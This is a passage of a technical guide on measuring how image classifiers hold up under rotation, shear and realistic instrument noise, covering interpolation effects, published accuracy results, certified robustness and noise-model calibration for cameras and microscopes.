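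## Rotation and shear

Rotation and shear move the contents of an image without adding to them. They occur when someone mounts a camera or a sample at an angle. Shear also appears in skewed microscope scans, in distorted diffraction patterns and in the small strains of a crystal surface under a tunnelling microscope. The severity of rotation and shear is easy to define exactly, but rotating a grid of pixels usually also blurs it and leaves empty corners, so a test that doesn't control for these effects measures them along with the rotation.

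### Moving the pixels

Let (x, y) be the position of a point, measured in pixels from the centre of the image. Rotation by an angle θ and horizontal shear by a factor m multiply this position by the matrices

R = [cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ]

S = [1, m; 0, 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Written out, rotation moves the point to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ), and shear moves it to (x + m y, y). The shear factor is the tangent of the angle at which upright lines lean. A factor of 0.1 therefore means 5.7°, and the nanoparticle classifier's failure point of 10.4° is a factor of 0.18. Image libraries differ on whether they expect the factor or the angle, and on whether y points up or down, which reverses the direction. Running the code on an image with a single off-centre dot settles both questions.

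Rotating an image by an angle θ moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r sin(θ/2). In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, each corner lies 158 pixels from the centre, so a 15° rotation moves it about 41 pixels. The middle of each edge moves about 29 pixels. A horizontal shear of 0.1 slides the top and bottom edges about 11 pixels in opposite directions.

Rotation preserves shapes, but shear distorts them. A 15° shear stretches the image by a seventh along one slanted axis and squeezes it by an eighth along the perpendicular axis, so the round outline of a spherical nanoparticle becomes an ellipse 1.3 times as long as it is wide. This distortion alone may cause a classifier to fail at telling spheres from short rods.

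Software doesn't send each old pixel to its new position, because most would land between grid points, leaving some new pixels empty and others with two values. It works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it applies the inverse transformation (rotation by −θ, or shear by −m) to find where that pixel came from, and reads the old image there. With a 15° rotation, the new pixel at (50, 20) came from (53.5, 6.4), which lies between four old pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the usual choice, averages the four with weights

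(1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance)

which here come to 33%, 29%, 20% and 18%, with the nearest pixel counting most.

Near the corners, the inverse transformation points outside the old image and the software has to invent a value, usually black. For rotations up to 90°, the share of a square frame to be filled is

1 − 2 / (1 + sin θ + cos θ)

or 7% at 10°, 10% at 15° and 17% at 45°. A shear by m leaves a share of m/4, which is 2.5% for a shear of 0.1.

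### Why shifts are easier than rotations

An operation f is *invariant* to a transformation g if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, and *equivariant* if transforming the input transforms the output in the same way:

invariant: f(g(x)) = f(x)

equivariant: f(g(x)) = g(f(x))

A classifier should give the same answer after any change to the image that preserves its label. One way to achieve this is to use equivariant layers and average their output over all positions.

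Convolution is equivariant to shifts because it applies the same weights everywhere. If an edge moves ten pixels to the right, the response to it also moves ten pixels to the right, and the average over positions hardly changes. Rotation changes which filters respond. A filter tuned to vertical edges gives no response once those edges are horizontal, so a different filter responds instead, and the later layers may never have learned to recognize the new combination. Jérémie and Perrinet (2022) explain the difference similarly in *Ultrafast Image Categorization in Biology and Neural Models*. Transformers combine distant parts of an image using attention, and *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (2022) points out that neither attention nor convolution is designed to handle rotation. Both kinds of network therefore depend on the orientations in their training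 data.

Convolutional networks don't handle even shifts perfectly. To save computation, they repeatedly shrink their internal maps, for example by keeping every second value. If one row of a map reads 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, keeping the first, third and fifth values gives 0, 9, 0. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the row reads 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, and the same rule gives 0, 0, 0, so the response disappears. A common remedy is to blur the map slightly before shrinking it. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) proposes a shrinking rule under which the paper's networks gave the same class before and after every shift. The proof covers shifts in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other, which doesn't happen in a camera.

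Rotation-equivariant networks share weights across orientations as well as positions. The basic version applies each filter in four copies, rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. When the image rotates by 90°, the responses rotate with it and move between copies, so averaging over copies and positions gives the same output for all four orientations. This guarantee doesn't cover other angles, such as 30°, but more complex designs with "steerable" filters cover continuous rotation. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) extends the idea to transformers and includes a version with hexagonal patches for 60° steps.

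Equivariance can help a lot. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rotated handwritten letters and digits to any angle, sheared them by up to 0.5 and rescaled them. An equivariant network that they had also trained on altered images classified 83.9% of these correctly, compared with 84.1% of the originals. But designers have to build equivariance in before training, so the owner of a frozen classifier can't add it.

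### Separating rotation from its side effects

Interpolation blurs fine detail. Where new pixels fall midway between two old columns, a pattern of alternating black and white columns turns uniformly grey. Bilinear interpolation also reduces the standard deviation of independent pixel noise by about a third on average. A classifier that relies on fine texture may therefore fail at 5° mainly because of this blur rather than the angle. To check this, the tester can rotate each image by θ and then back by −θ. This returns the object to upright but interpolates the image twice, so the resulting drop in accuracy tends to overstate the harm from a single rotation's blur. If a larger original exists, rotating it before shrinking it avoids most of the blur.

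The filled corners are a new visual cue that affects networks' predictions. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) filled the empty areas with either black or a mirror image of the picture, and found that accuracy dropped considerably when training and testing used different fills. One of their networks, trained on photographs with random shifts and rotations of up to 30°, correctly classified 69.3% of randomly rotated photographs but only 66.0% of untouched ones, possibly because nearly all its training images had black borders.

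A circular mask removes this cue by blacking out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, in both the upright and the rotated images. This keeps 79% of the picture and leaves no corners to fill. The mask usually lowers accuracy by itself, so the baseline has to be accuracy on the masked upright images. For shear, the circle must be slightly smaller, with a radius of 112/√(1 + m²) pixels instead of 112.

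Rotation also pushes the original corners out of the frame, sometimes with part of the object. Padding each image with a wide border before rotating it prevents this. When Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on padded ImageNet photographs, accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 23.8% when each photograph was rotated to its worst angle, so lost corners can't explain most of the drop they found. A frozen classifier hasn't trained on padded images, and padding makes the object smaller once the image is resized to 224 pixels, so this test also needs its own baseline, measured on padded images that haven't been rotated.

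Some rotations change the label. A printed 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a traffic sign that points left can end up pointing right. The tester should limit the angle for such classes or score them separately. The effect on labels is less clear for handwritten digits. In experiments by Lindner and colleagues, a network trained on digits at every orientation classified 98.7% of altered test digits correctly. Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of that set, so most of them must differ in more than their orientation. Training only on upright digits doesn't require a classifier to learn those differences.

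Rotation barely affects other classes. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) plotted confidence against rotation angle for each class and found a flat line for oranges, while confidence in objects with an axis of symmetry recovered at 180°. An average over classes can therefore look good just because many of the objects are round. In the nanoparticle laboratory, the particles presumably land on the film at random angles, so the training images already cover rotation and a shear test is more informative.

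The most direct control is to rotate the object before imaging it. A microscopist can turn the sample holder by 15° about the viewing axis, take a new image, and compare it with the original image rotated digitally by the same angle. A turntable, however, shows new sides of the object, which rotating a photograph cannot imitate. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) describes an experiment in which a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus were filmed on a turntable. The scores from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions, changed with the angle and were highest for the correct animal when the toy stood side-on.

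### Losses on photographs, digits and malware

Maheshwari (2022), in *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, ran unmodified networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The results in per cent correct, for two convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16, include:

| Change | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 78.3 | 76.6 |
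| Rotation by 5° | 75.5 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| Rotation by 10° | 74.5 | 77.1 | 74.4 |
| Rotation by 25° | 69.4 | 73.2 | 69.1 |
| Rotation by 45° | 60.9 | 65.9 | 59.9 |
| Rotation by 90° | 49.7 | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| Upside-down flip | 51.6 | 54.1 | 46.9 |
| Shift right by a quarter of the width | 71.2 | 74.0 | 72.0 |

Changing an image's orientation lowers accuracy by itself. A vertical flip involves no interpolation, filled corners or cropping, yet it lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by almost 25 points. A left-right flip lowers it by only 0.2 points, so mirroring is not the cause.

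Shifting a 224-pixel image by 56 pixels empties a quarter of the frame, and ResNet-50 loses 5 points. A 45° rotation moves pixels by about 66 pixels on average and empties only 17% of the frame, but the model loses 15 points. This would be expected if convolution copes better with shifts than with rotations. The transformer shows the same pattern even though it has no convolutional layers beyond its first step, so training must also play a part. ImageNet photographs show objects in many positions but mostly upright.

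The same kind of network can look much more robust to rotation on an easier task. Jérémie and Perrinet added up the confidences of VGG-16, an older ImageNet network, over all its animal classes to decide whether a photograph contained an animal. On 1,200 test images, half of them with animals, random rotation lowered accuracy from 0.99 to 0.85. For man-made objects, accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. Flipping the images upside down lowered the animal detector's accuracy by only three points, perhaps because an upside-down dog is still obviously an animal even if its breed is harder to tell.

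Accuracy peaked at 0°, ±90° and 180°. Jérémie and Perrinet suggest that the peaks come from VGG-16's original training. But those are the only angles at which a square image needs no interpolation or filled corners, so these changes to the image may cause part of the loss at other angles. Repeating the test with a circular mask, and with images rotated and then returned to their original orientation, would help separate the effects of processing from those of orientation.

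Published accuracy figures for shear are rare, but *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) includes one among its results for 15 corruptions of the MNIST test set. A plain convolutional network that classified 99.22% of the clean digits correctly scored 97.68% under shear, 93.73% under rotation and 56.33% under shifts. Even a convolutional network can do poorly on shifted digits because MNIST digits are centered in the frame and small networks often end in layers with separate weights for each position, so they learn little about digits elsewhere.

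Mu and Gilmer tested each corruption at only one severity, chosen to cause errors without hiding the digit, so these figures can't establish that shear is less harmful to accuracy than rotation. The shear they used may simply have been milder. Brief extra training on each corruption raised accuracy above 99% in all three cases, which suggests that the network could have recognised the altered digits if it had seen such examples. When the extra training covered every corruption except rotation, accuracy on rotated digits rose only to 94.33%.

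Rotation also did the most harm in the malware image study described earlier, although the right malware family still appeared among the five closest matches at least 91% of the time, compared with 98.5% on clean images. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* attributes the drop to rotation disturbing the arrangement of the bytes. Interpolation during rotation may also contribute by blurring encrypted sections of a program, which look like fine noise.

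It is also unclear what the rotation represents. Software lays out a program's bytes row by row, so the image is always upright, and there is no camera to tilt it. A more realistic test would insert a few harmless bytes near the start of the file, which would shift all later bytes along the rows and wrap some onto the next row.

### Large pretrained models

Rotation still affects newer vision models, which train on far more images. DINOv2, a general-purpose model from Meta, turns an image into numerical descriptions, called features, for use in other tasks. *What DINO saw* (2026) froze the model and trained a simple layer on its features to label each region of a photograph. The overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.762 to 0.456 after a 90° rotation, even though the features were rotated back before labelling. Shifting the photograph, with pixels re-entering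 on the other side, only lowered the score to 0.760. A 90° rotation adds no blur or filled corners, so these can't explain the drop. The scores measure region labelling and don't translate into classification accuracy.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of printed and handwritten characters before and after rotation. Similarity stayed high up to about 30° and then fell, fastest in DINOv2 and more slowly in Google's SigLIP. A fall in similarity doesn't prove that a classifier will fail, but *Feature Lenses* (2020) found that lower similarity went together with classification failures when an older network, ResNet-101, classified rotated and rescaled ImageNet photographs.

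Qiu and colleagues also asked chatbots that accept images whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. They rotated photographs and sketches in steps of 90° to avoid blank corners, but also used smaller steps for characters from 50 writing systems, from 10° to 90°. GPT-5.2 was right for 99.5% of photographs, 92.3% of sketches and 75.6% of characters, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 92.7%, 86.5% and 76.9%. Newer models have since replaced both. Because the step sizes differed, the gap between characters and photographs isn't due to content alone. Recognising a rotated copy is also a different task from naming an object, and a model could do one well and the other badly.

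SI-Score tests classification more directly, using objects cut out of ImageNet photographs, rotated and pasted onto new backgrounds. Only the object is rotated, so the image has no empty corners. Lindner and colleagues report 48.0% accuracy for ResNet-50 and 38.8% for ViT-B/16 on the rotated objects. The new backgrounds probably cause some of the errors, so the drop from ordinary ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure the effect of rotation alone.

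They then tried to undo the rotation without changing the weights. Their method rotates each image to 17 evenly spaced angles, compares the features of each version with those of stored training images, and classifies the version with the closest match. ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 60.7%, compared with 54.9% for averaging predictions over 16 angles. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) reports a similar method that uses CLIP and other large models to select the most natural-looking of eight orientations.

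Such a step might restore a frozen classifier's accuracy, but it needs many more runs of the network per image. In other experiments by Lindner and colleagues, it also lowered accuracy on images that were already upright. They reduced this loss by correcting only the images that looked unusual. As with a noise filter, the corrected system needs its own severity sweep.

### Average, worst-case and certified accuracy

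A figure for "accuracy within ±30°" can mean several things. Engstrom and colleagues measured two of them on networks with ordinary training. They either rotated each image by one random angle or tried 31 angles, two degrees apart, and counted the image as correct only if the network was right at all of them:

| Images | Upright (%) | One random angle (%) | All 31 angles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.3 | 95.7 | 71.0 |
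| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.6 | 75.4 | 24.7 |
| ImageNet photographs | 76.0 | 67.9 | 45.0 |

On ImageNet, the network misclassified 32% of images when they were rotated by a random angle, but it misclassified 55% at one or more angles. It often classified an image correctly at angles between those that caused errors. The smallest angle that causes an error is therefore a poor guide to the results at larger angles.

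The average error rate over random angles estimates the error rate in use if the angles in use have the same distribution. Computing it takes one run of the network per image, as in an ordinary test. If a sample holder is stuck at 12° for a whole session, the accuracy at 12° is the relevant number, and the average accuracy over ±30° may overstate it.

The worst-case figure suits a user who needs the right answer at every angle, or who expects someone to choose the angle deliberately. Computing it took 31 runs per image here, and 775 when Engstrom and colleagues combined the rotations with 25 shifts. Their full search lowered accuracy on ImageNet to 31.4%, and ten random tries per image lowered it to 47.8%. A search that followed the gradient, the standard method for attacks on individual pixels, lowered it only to 63.1% because it kept getting stuck in local optima. Relying on the gradient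 search would therefore have overstated worst-case accuracy by about a factor of two.

Even a test at 31 angles skips the angles between them. A network might be right at 10° and 12° but wrong at 11°, so the true worst-case accuracy is at most the measured one. A mathematical certificate covers the skipped angles by proving that the network's prediction for one image stays the same throughout an interval of angles.

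*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes this as much harder than certifying small changes in brightness, because each pixel's value follows a complicated curve as the angle changes. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, handle the curve in steps:

1. They compute the pixel's value at several angles in a narrow interval and fit one straight line below these values and one above.
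2. They calculate a limit on how fast the value can change with angle, and use it to move the lines apart until the whole curve must lie between them.
3. They pass the limits for all the pixels through the network, which gives a lowest and a highest possible score for each class.
4. If the lowest score for the correct class is above the highest score for every other class, the answer is certain for the whole interval.

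Narrower intervals give tighter limits. For MNIST digits rotated by up to ±30°, splitting the range into 6° steps certified 86% of the images, and 1° steps certified 98%, at 0.4 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, this method certified 65% of the images for rotations of up to 10°, out of the 74% that the network classified correctly when upright. This took as little as 1.9 seconds per image, whereas an earlier tool needed 40 minutes. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the method certified 18% for rotations of up to 5°, at 3.7 seconds per image. Each figure comes from only 100 test images, so the 18% could be from about 12% to 27% on a larger set.

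Cohen and colleagues certified all 100 MNIST digits and 69% of the CIFAR-10 images for shears between −2 and 2. These bounds are presumably percentages, since a shear factor of 2 would push the top row of a digit out of the frame. If so, the certificates cover only small shears, since a 2% shear moves the top edge of a 28-pixel digit by less than a third of a pixel.

An image without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the computed bounds may have been too loose. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy found by searching over angles, provided both use the same network and images. Running the search first saves proof time, since a single misclassified angle shows that an image is vulnerable and only the remaining images need a proof. A certificate holds only for the interpolation and fill methods assumed in the proof, and computing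 it requires the network's weights, so this approach can't be used on a classifier available only through an API.

Certifying a classifier against real camera movements is harder still. When a camera tips forward or turns sideways, nearer parts of the scene grow and parallel lines converge, which no combination of rotation and shear can reproduce. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports certificates for movements of up to 5°. When the camera rolled about its viewing axis, which rotates the image, 61% of MNIST cases and 69% of CIFAR-10 cases passed. When it tipped forward or back, only 5% and 10% did. For networks that read traffic signs, no case passed for either movement, and 178 attempts ran out of time.

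## Choosing a noise model that matches the instrument

Unlike rotation and shear, noise changes an image's brightness values. Two images with the same average amount of noise can still affect a classifier differently, for example because the noise is strongest in the bright areas of one and equally strong everywhere in the other. For the accuracy curve to describe a particular camera, microscope or scanner, the noise model needs to match how that instrument records an image.

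### From the source to the stored pixel

Photons and electrons arrive one at a time, at irregular times. A pixel that receives 100 photons per exposure on average may collect 93 in one frame and 108 in the next. This variation, known as shot noise, comes from the beam, so even a perfect detector would record it.

Some detectors then spread the signal. In many electron microscopes, each electron strikes a scintillator, a material that gives off a flash of light that reaches several camera pixels. The shot noise in those pixels is therefore partly correlated.

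Heat also frees electrons inside a sensor, even in the dark. This dark current grows with exposure time and has its own shot noise. Some pixels produce much more of it than others. *Denoising the Deep Sky* (2026), which models the noise of astronomical cameras, describes bright spots that stay in the same place and grow roughly in proportion to exposure time.

The readout electronics turn the collected charge into a voltage and amplify it. This adds read noise, which is about equally strong in bright and dark pixels. If one circuit serves a whole row of pixels, a fluctuation in it brightens or darkens the entire row, leaving a stripe. Scanning instruments such as tunnelling microscopes also produce stripes, because they measure one point at a time and slow drift gives neighbouring lines slightly different average values.

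Pixels also differ permanently in offset and sensitivity, which leaves a fixed pattern in every frame. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) adds black-level error, an incorrect zero point for "no light". According to the paper, shot noise plus simple Gaussian read noise is insufficient for realistic low-light photographs.

A converter then turns the voltage into whole numbers. It clips everything above full scale, so a saturated area shows no noise. Rounding adds an error of about 0.29 steps. If one step equals two electrons, the error is 0.6 electrons, which hardly matters. An 8-bit copy might have 100 electrons per step, and rounding would then remove most of a read noise of 5 electrons. JPEG compression removes more of the fine noise and adds errors across blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.

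Few tests need every term in the noise model. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) simulates six of them for dark photographs, where read noise, row noise and fixed-pattern noise can be about as large as the signal. In a bright image, shot noise is usually larger than the rest.

### Formulas for common instruments

**Poisson noise** describes detectors that count single photons or electrons. If the mean count is μ, the probability of recording k counts is

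P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean μ, so the standard deviation is √μ. The standard deviation is 10 for a mean count of 100, or 10% of the mean, and 2 for a mean count of 4, or 50%. *Developing and Evaluating Deep Neural Network-based Denoising for Nanoparticle TEM Images* (2021) confirmed that images from an electron-counting microscope camera follow this distribution.

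Some counting detectors do not produce Poisson noise. A single-photon camera adds up N short frames, and in each frame a pixel records at most one detection, however many photons arrive. *Practical Noise Modeling for SPAD Intensity Imaging* (2026) therefore uses a binomial distribution with N trials, each with a success probability of 1 − e^(−S/N), where S is the expected signal. For an expected signal of 100 spread over 100 frames, the average count is 63 and the standard deviation is 4.8. A Poisson model with the same average would give a standard deviation of about 8.

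**Gaussian noise** adds a random number with the same standard deviation σ to every pixel:

y = x + n, with n drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here x is the noise-free brightness and y is the recorded value. This formula suits read noise and the thermal noise of amplifiers. It is also the usual choice in general robustness tests because it needs only one setting.

**Poisson–Gaussian noise** combines the two and suits ordinary cameras, many X-ray detectors and fluorescence microscopes:

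y = a · Poisson(x / a) + n, with n drawn from N(0, b)

variance of y = a x + b

The factor a is the brightness that one detected particle adds, and b is the variance of the read noise. *Self-Supervised Poisson-Gaussian Denoising* (2020) uses this model for fluorescence images and also tests its method on real images, because real data may not follow the theory.

Suppose a camera has read noise of 5 electrons and records one count per electron. Independent noise sources add as squares, so at a mean of 100 counts the total is √(100 + 25) = 11.2:

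| Mean count | Shot noise | Read noise | Total | Total as share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 5.4 | 135% |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 28% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 11.2 | 11% |
| 400 | 20 | 5 | 20.6 | 5% |

Adding constant Gaussian noise everywhere at the strength measured in a mid-grey area, 11.2, would make the darkest areas twice as noisy as they really are and the brightest about half as noisy. The test would then understate the robustness of a classifier that depends on faint detail and overstate the robustness of one that depends on bright detail.

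**Rician noise** occurs in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The scanner measures a signal with two components, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the displayed image is usually the combined magnitude. *A spatially variant high-order variational model for Rician noise removal* gives it as

m = √((u + n₁)² + n₂²)

where u is the true signal and n₁ and n₂ are the two noise values. The resulting distribution is

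p(m) = (m / σ²) exp(−(m² + u²) / 2σ²) I₀(m u / σ²)

in which I₀ is a standard function, the modified Bessel function of order zero. A tester doesn't need to evaluate it, since drawing n₁ and n₂ and applying the formula for m produces the right noise.

A magnitude can't be negative, so the noise also brightens dark areas. *Nonlocal Means-Based Denoising for Medical Images* notes that the distribution is close to Gaussian where the signal is strong and Rayleigh where there is no signal. The mean of a Rayleigh distribution is 1.25σ, so the black background of a brain scan turns grey, whereas plain Gaussian noise would leave its average brightness unchanged. Scanners with several receiver coils need further changes to the noise model. According to *Lowering the thermal noise barrier in functional brain mapping*, combining magnitude images from different coils gives a non-central chi distribution,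 and parallel imaging, a way of scanning faster, amplifies the noise more in some parts of the image than in others.

**Speckle** multiplies the signal instead of adding to it:

y = x · s, where s has a mean of 1

Speckle multiplies each pixel's brightness by a random factor, s. It appears in radar, ultrasound and laser imaging, where waves scattered from many points too close together to resolve reinforce or cancel one another. In a single radar intensity image, s typically follows an exponential distribution, so an area with a mean brightness of 100 also has a standard deviation of 100. Averaging L independent images divides the standard deviation by √L. Ultrasound machines usually display the logarithm of the echo strength, which turns the multiplication into an addition, so the tester should apply speckle before the logarithm is taken.

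### Noise that neighbouring pixels share

All these formulas describe one pixel at a time. A classifier's early layers combine many pixels, and the noise that remains after combining them depends on how much of it they share. If a 7-by-7 filter averages 49 pixels with independent noise, the noise falls sevenfold, from 7 units to 1. If all 49 pixels have exactly the same error, the average has that error too and the noise stays at 7 units. In general, for n pixels with a correlation of ρ between every pair, the standard deviation of the average is

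σ √((1 + (n − 1) ρ) / n)

The term 1 + (n − 1)ρ is the design effect again, applied to pixels instead of repeated test results. Even with a correlation of 0.1, averaging 49 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of only 2.9.

Shared noise isn't always worse, though. A filter that subtracts the left half of a patch from the right half cancels an error common to both. The same filter turned 90 degrees detects horizontal edges and responds strongly to row stripes. Two noise models with the same standard deviation per pixel can therefore produce very different accuracy curves.

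Electron microscopes with scintillators show how to model such noise. Larsen, Lomholdt and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Noise Limitations of Neural Network Segmentations in High-Resolution Transmission Electron Microscopy*, analysed empty regions of images of a gold nanoparticle. They computed the strength of the noise at each spatial frequency, from broad variations to fine grain, and fitted the curve

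MTF(q) = (1 − C) / (1 + (q / c₀)^c₃) + C

The modulation transfer function (MTF) measures how much of a pattern survives the detector at each spatial frequency q, given as a fraction of the highest frequency the pixel grid can record. The parameter c₀ is roughly the frequency at which half the pattern survives, and c₃ sets how steeply the curve falls. At higher doses, c₀ was about 0.27, so the scintillator had blurred away most of the finest grain.

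The constant C represents noise that enters after the scintillator and therefore stays independent from pixel to pixel. Larsen and colleagues related it to the dose N_D, in electrons per pixel, by

C² = N₀ / (N₀ + N_D)

and found N₀ = 0.01. At a dose of 0.01 electrons per pixel, half the noise variance comes from the readout, and at one electron per pixel only 1% does. To simulate an image, they draw Poisson noise for the dose, blur the result with the MTF, and then add separate Poisson noise with mean N₀. If a tester blurred the clean image first and drew the shot noise afterwards, the noise would be independent in every pixel, which is wrong for this detector.

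Software can also correlate noise. A tomography scanner measures projections and computes the image from them, so each measurement contributes to many pixels. Prakash, Delbracio and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Unsupervised Diversity Denoising and Artefact Removal*, work through a simple case. They write the measurements as y = A s + e, where s is the object, A describes the scanner and e is independent noise. One standard reconstruction is

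x = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀ y

where λ controls the smoothing. The matrix in front of y mixes the values of e, so the noise in x is correlated. The reconstruction also causes an error that depends on the object and remains even if e is zero. For such instruments, the tester should add noise to the raw measurements and rerun the reconstruction.

### Calibrating the model from measurements

A noise model's settings should come from the instrument itself, at the exposure, gain and temperature used in practice. Calibration starts with dark frames, which the tester records with the lens covered or the beam blocked. Averaging many dark frames gives the offset and the fixed pattern, including any hot pixels. Subtracting this average from each frame leaves the read noise and the shot noise of the dark current. Bias frames, which have zero exposure time, contain almost no dark current, so the tester can use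 them to measure the read noise separately. *Denoising the Deep Sky* then averages the remaining noise along each row to measure the stripes, and models row and pixel variations separately.

The tester next records pairs of flat fields, which are images of an evenly lit blank surface, at a series of brightness levels. Subtracting one image of a pair from the other removes the fixed pattern and any uneven lighting. The difference contains the random noise of both frames, so half its variance is the noise variance of a single frame.

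A plot of variance against mean brightness x should be a straight line, ax + b. If the slope a is 0.5 and the intercept b is 6.25, for example, each electron adds 0.5 to the stored value, and the read noise is √6.25 = 2.5 stored units, or 5 electrons. The industry group EMVA has standardised this measurement, known as the photon transfer curve, for machine-vision cameras.

Researchers can sometimes do without flat fields. *Deep Denoising For Scientific Discovery* (2020) computed the mean and variance at every position over 40 electron-microscope frames and found a linear relationship between them, as expected for Poisson noise. This works only if the specimen stays still, because movement adds variance along every edge.

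A bend in the line is a sign that the camera clips or processes its data. Jaehne explains in *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* that a linear model without preprocessing no longer suits a growing number of cameras, so the 2021 release of the EMVA standard added a more general procedure.

Processing can also spoil a calibration even when the measurements still fit a straight line. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, calibrated two Sony cameras and two lenses of an iPhone 11 Pro. At one sensitivity setting, the iPhone's measurements fitted a straight line almost perfectly. But the slope levelled off as sensitivity increased, when it should have kept rising. Photographs of textured scenes at the same settings had obvious noise that the flat fields lacked. The phone was evidently smoothing uniform areas even in its raw files,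 so flat fields underestimated the noise in ordinary pictures. Bhatt and Kaiser corrected the slopes using the textured scenes.

The variance line doesn't show whether noise is correlated between pixels. To check this, the tester takes a dark frame or a blank region, subtracts the average and computes the power spectrum, which shows how much noise there is at each spatial frequency. Independent noise gives a flat spectrum, blur makes the spectrum fall at high frequencies, and regular stripes add a sharp peak. The autocorrelation gives the same information in terms of the distance between pixels. A quick check that needs no Fourier transform is to average blocks of 7 by 7 pixels. If this cuts the standard deviation of the noise by clearly less than a factor of seven, the noise is correlated between pixels.

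The last step is to compare artificial and measured noise on frames that were not used to fit the noise model. The tester can photograph the same objects with a long and a short exposure, add artificial noise to the long exposures, and check whether they match the short ones in variance at each brightness, share of extreme values, and power spectrum. The most relevant comparison is the frozen classifier's accuracy on the two sets. If it gets 88% right with artificial noise and 81% with real noise, the noise model is missing something that affects this classifier, even if the histograms agree.

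Bhatt and Kaiser made a similar comparison with NAFNet, a frozen noise-removal network that they had not trained on their cameras. For the iPhone's main lens, the cleaned images reached a PSNR of 25.9 decibels with real noise, 27.8 with their calibrated noise and about 31.2 with noise from the manufacturer's own profile. Calibration closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the manufacturer's profile and real noise, but real noise was still harder to remove. For the more expensive Sony camera, calibration left a gap of 1.31 decibels, hardly better than the 1.36 left by Adobe's ready-made profile. The test patches came from the same photographs they had used for tuning, so new scenes could show larger gaps.

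A calibration from one session may not hold in the next. Sytwu, Rangel DaCosta and Scott (2023), in *Generalization Across Experimental Parameters in Machine Learning Analysis*, imaged gold nanoparticles in four microscope sessions with the same nominal settings. Networks trained on one session did poorly on the others until the team corrected each image for uneven illumination. A laboratory should therefore repeat at least the flat fields in every session, or include the differences between sessions in its noise model.

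### Pasting in recorded noise

A tester can record an instrument's noise and add it to clean images instead of fitting a formula. Recorded noise includes stripes, hot pixels and correlations that a formula can miss. For the iPhone, Bhatt and Kaiser replaced the Gaussian read noise in each image with one of ten recorded dark frames. The dark frames made the noise more realistic on the iPhone but had no measurable benefit on the Sony cameras, whose read noise was negligible.

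A dark frame contains no shot noise from the image itself, so the tester still has to add it with a formula. The frame must also keep its position, since moving it would put the hot pixels in the wrong places. With only ten frames, the same noise patterns repeat, however many test images there are.

The clean images already contain some noise. For detectors that count single particles, the tester can simulate a lower dose exactly by keeping each recorded count with a fixed probability, such as 4% to go from 100 counts to 4. The result has the correct Poisson noise for the lower dose, whereas scaling down the counts and drawing new Poisson noise makes the image slightly too noisy.

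McKnight, Pierce and colleagues (2023), in *GANs and alternative methods of synthetic noise generation for domain adaption*, compared recorded and artificial noise for a classifier that finds defects in ultrasound scans of carbon-fibre parts. They simulated clean defect images, added noise in four ways, trained a network on each version and tested it on real scans. Every score is an average over 100 training runs:

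| Noise in the simulated training images | F1 on real scans |
|---|---|
| None | 0.394 |
| Independent pixels with the same histogram as real noise | 0.629 |
| Recorded noise, pasted in | 0.688 |
| Structured and random noise, added to the raw echoes | 0.738 |
| Noise produced by a network trained on real scans | 0.843 |

Pasted noise did better than independent noise with a matching histogram, perhaps because it kept the pattern left by the layers of carbon fibre. Adding modelled noise to the raw echoes did better still. Each pixel in these scans is the strongest echo within a short time window, so adding two finished images doesn't give the same result as adding the signals before taking the maximum.

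The comparison isn't entirely fair to pasting. McKnight and colleagues discarded images in which the noise was stronger than the defect, which left 83 of the 154 pasted images, while the learned method kept all 154. A stress test has to include such images because they are the most likely to cause errors. They also clipped pixels whose sum exceeded the maximum brightness, which flattens the noise on the strongest echoes.

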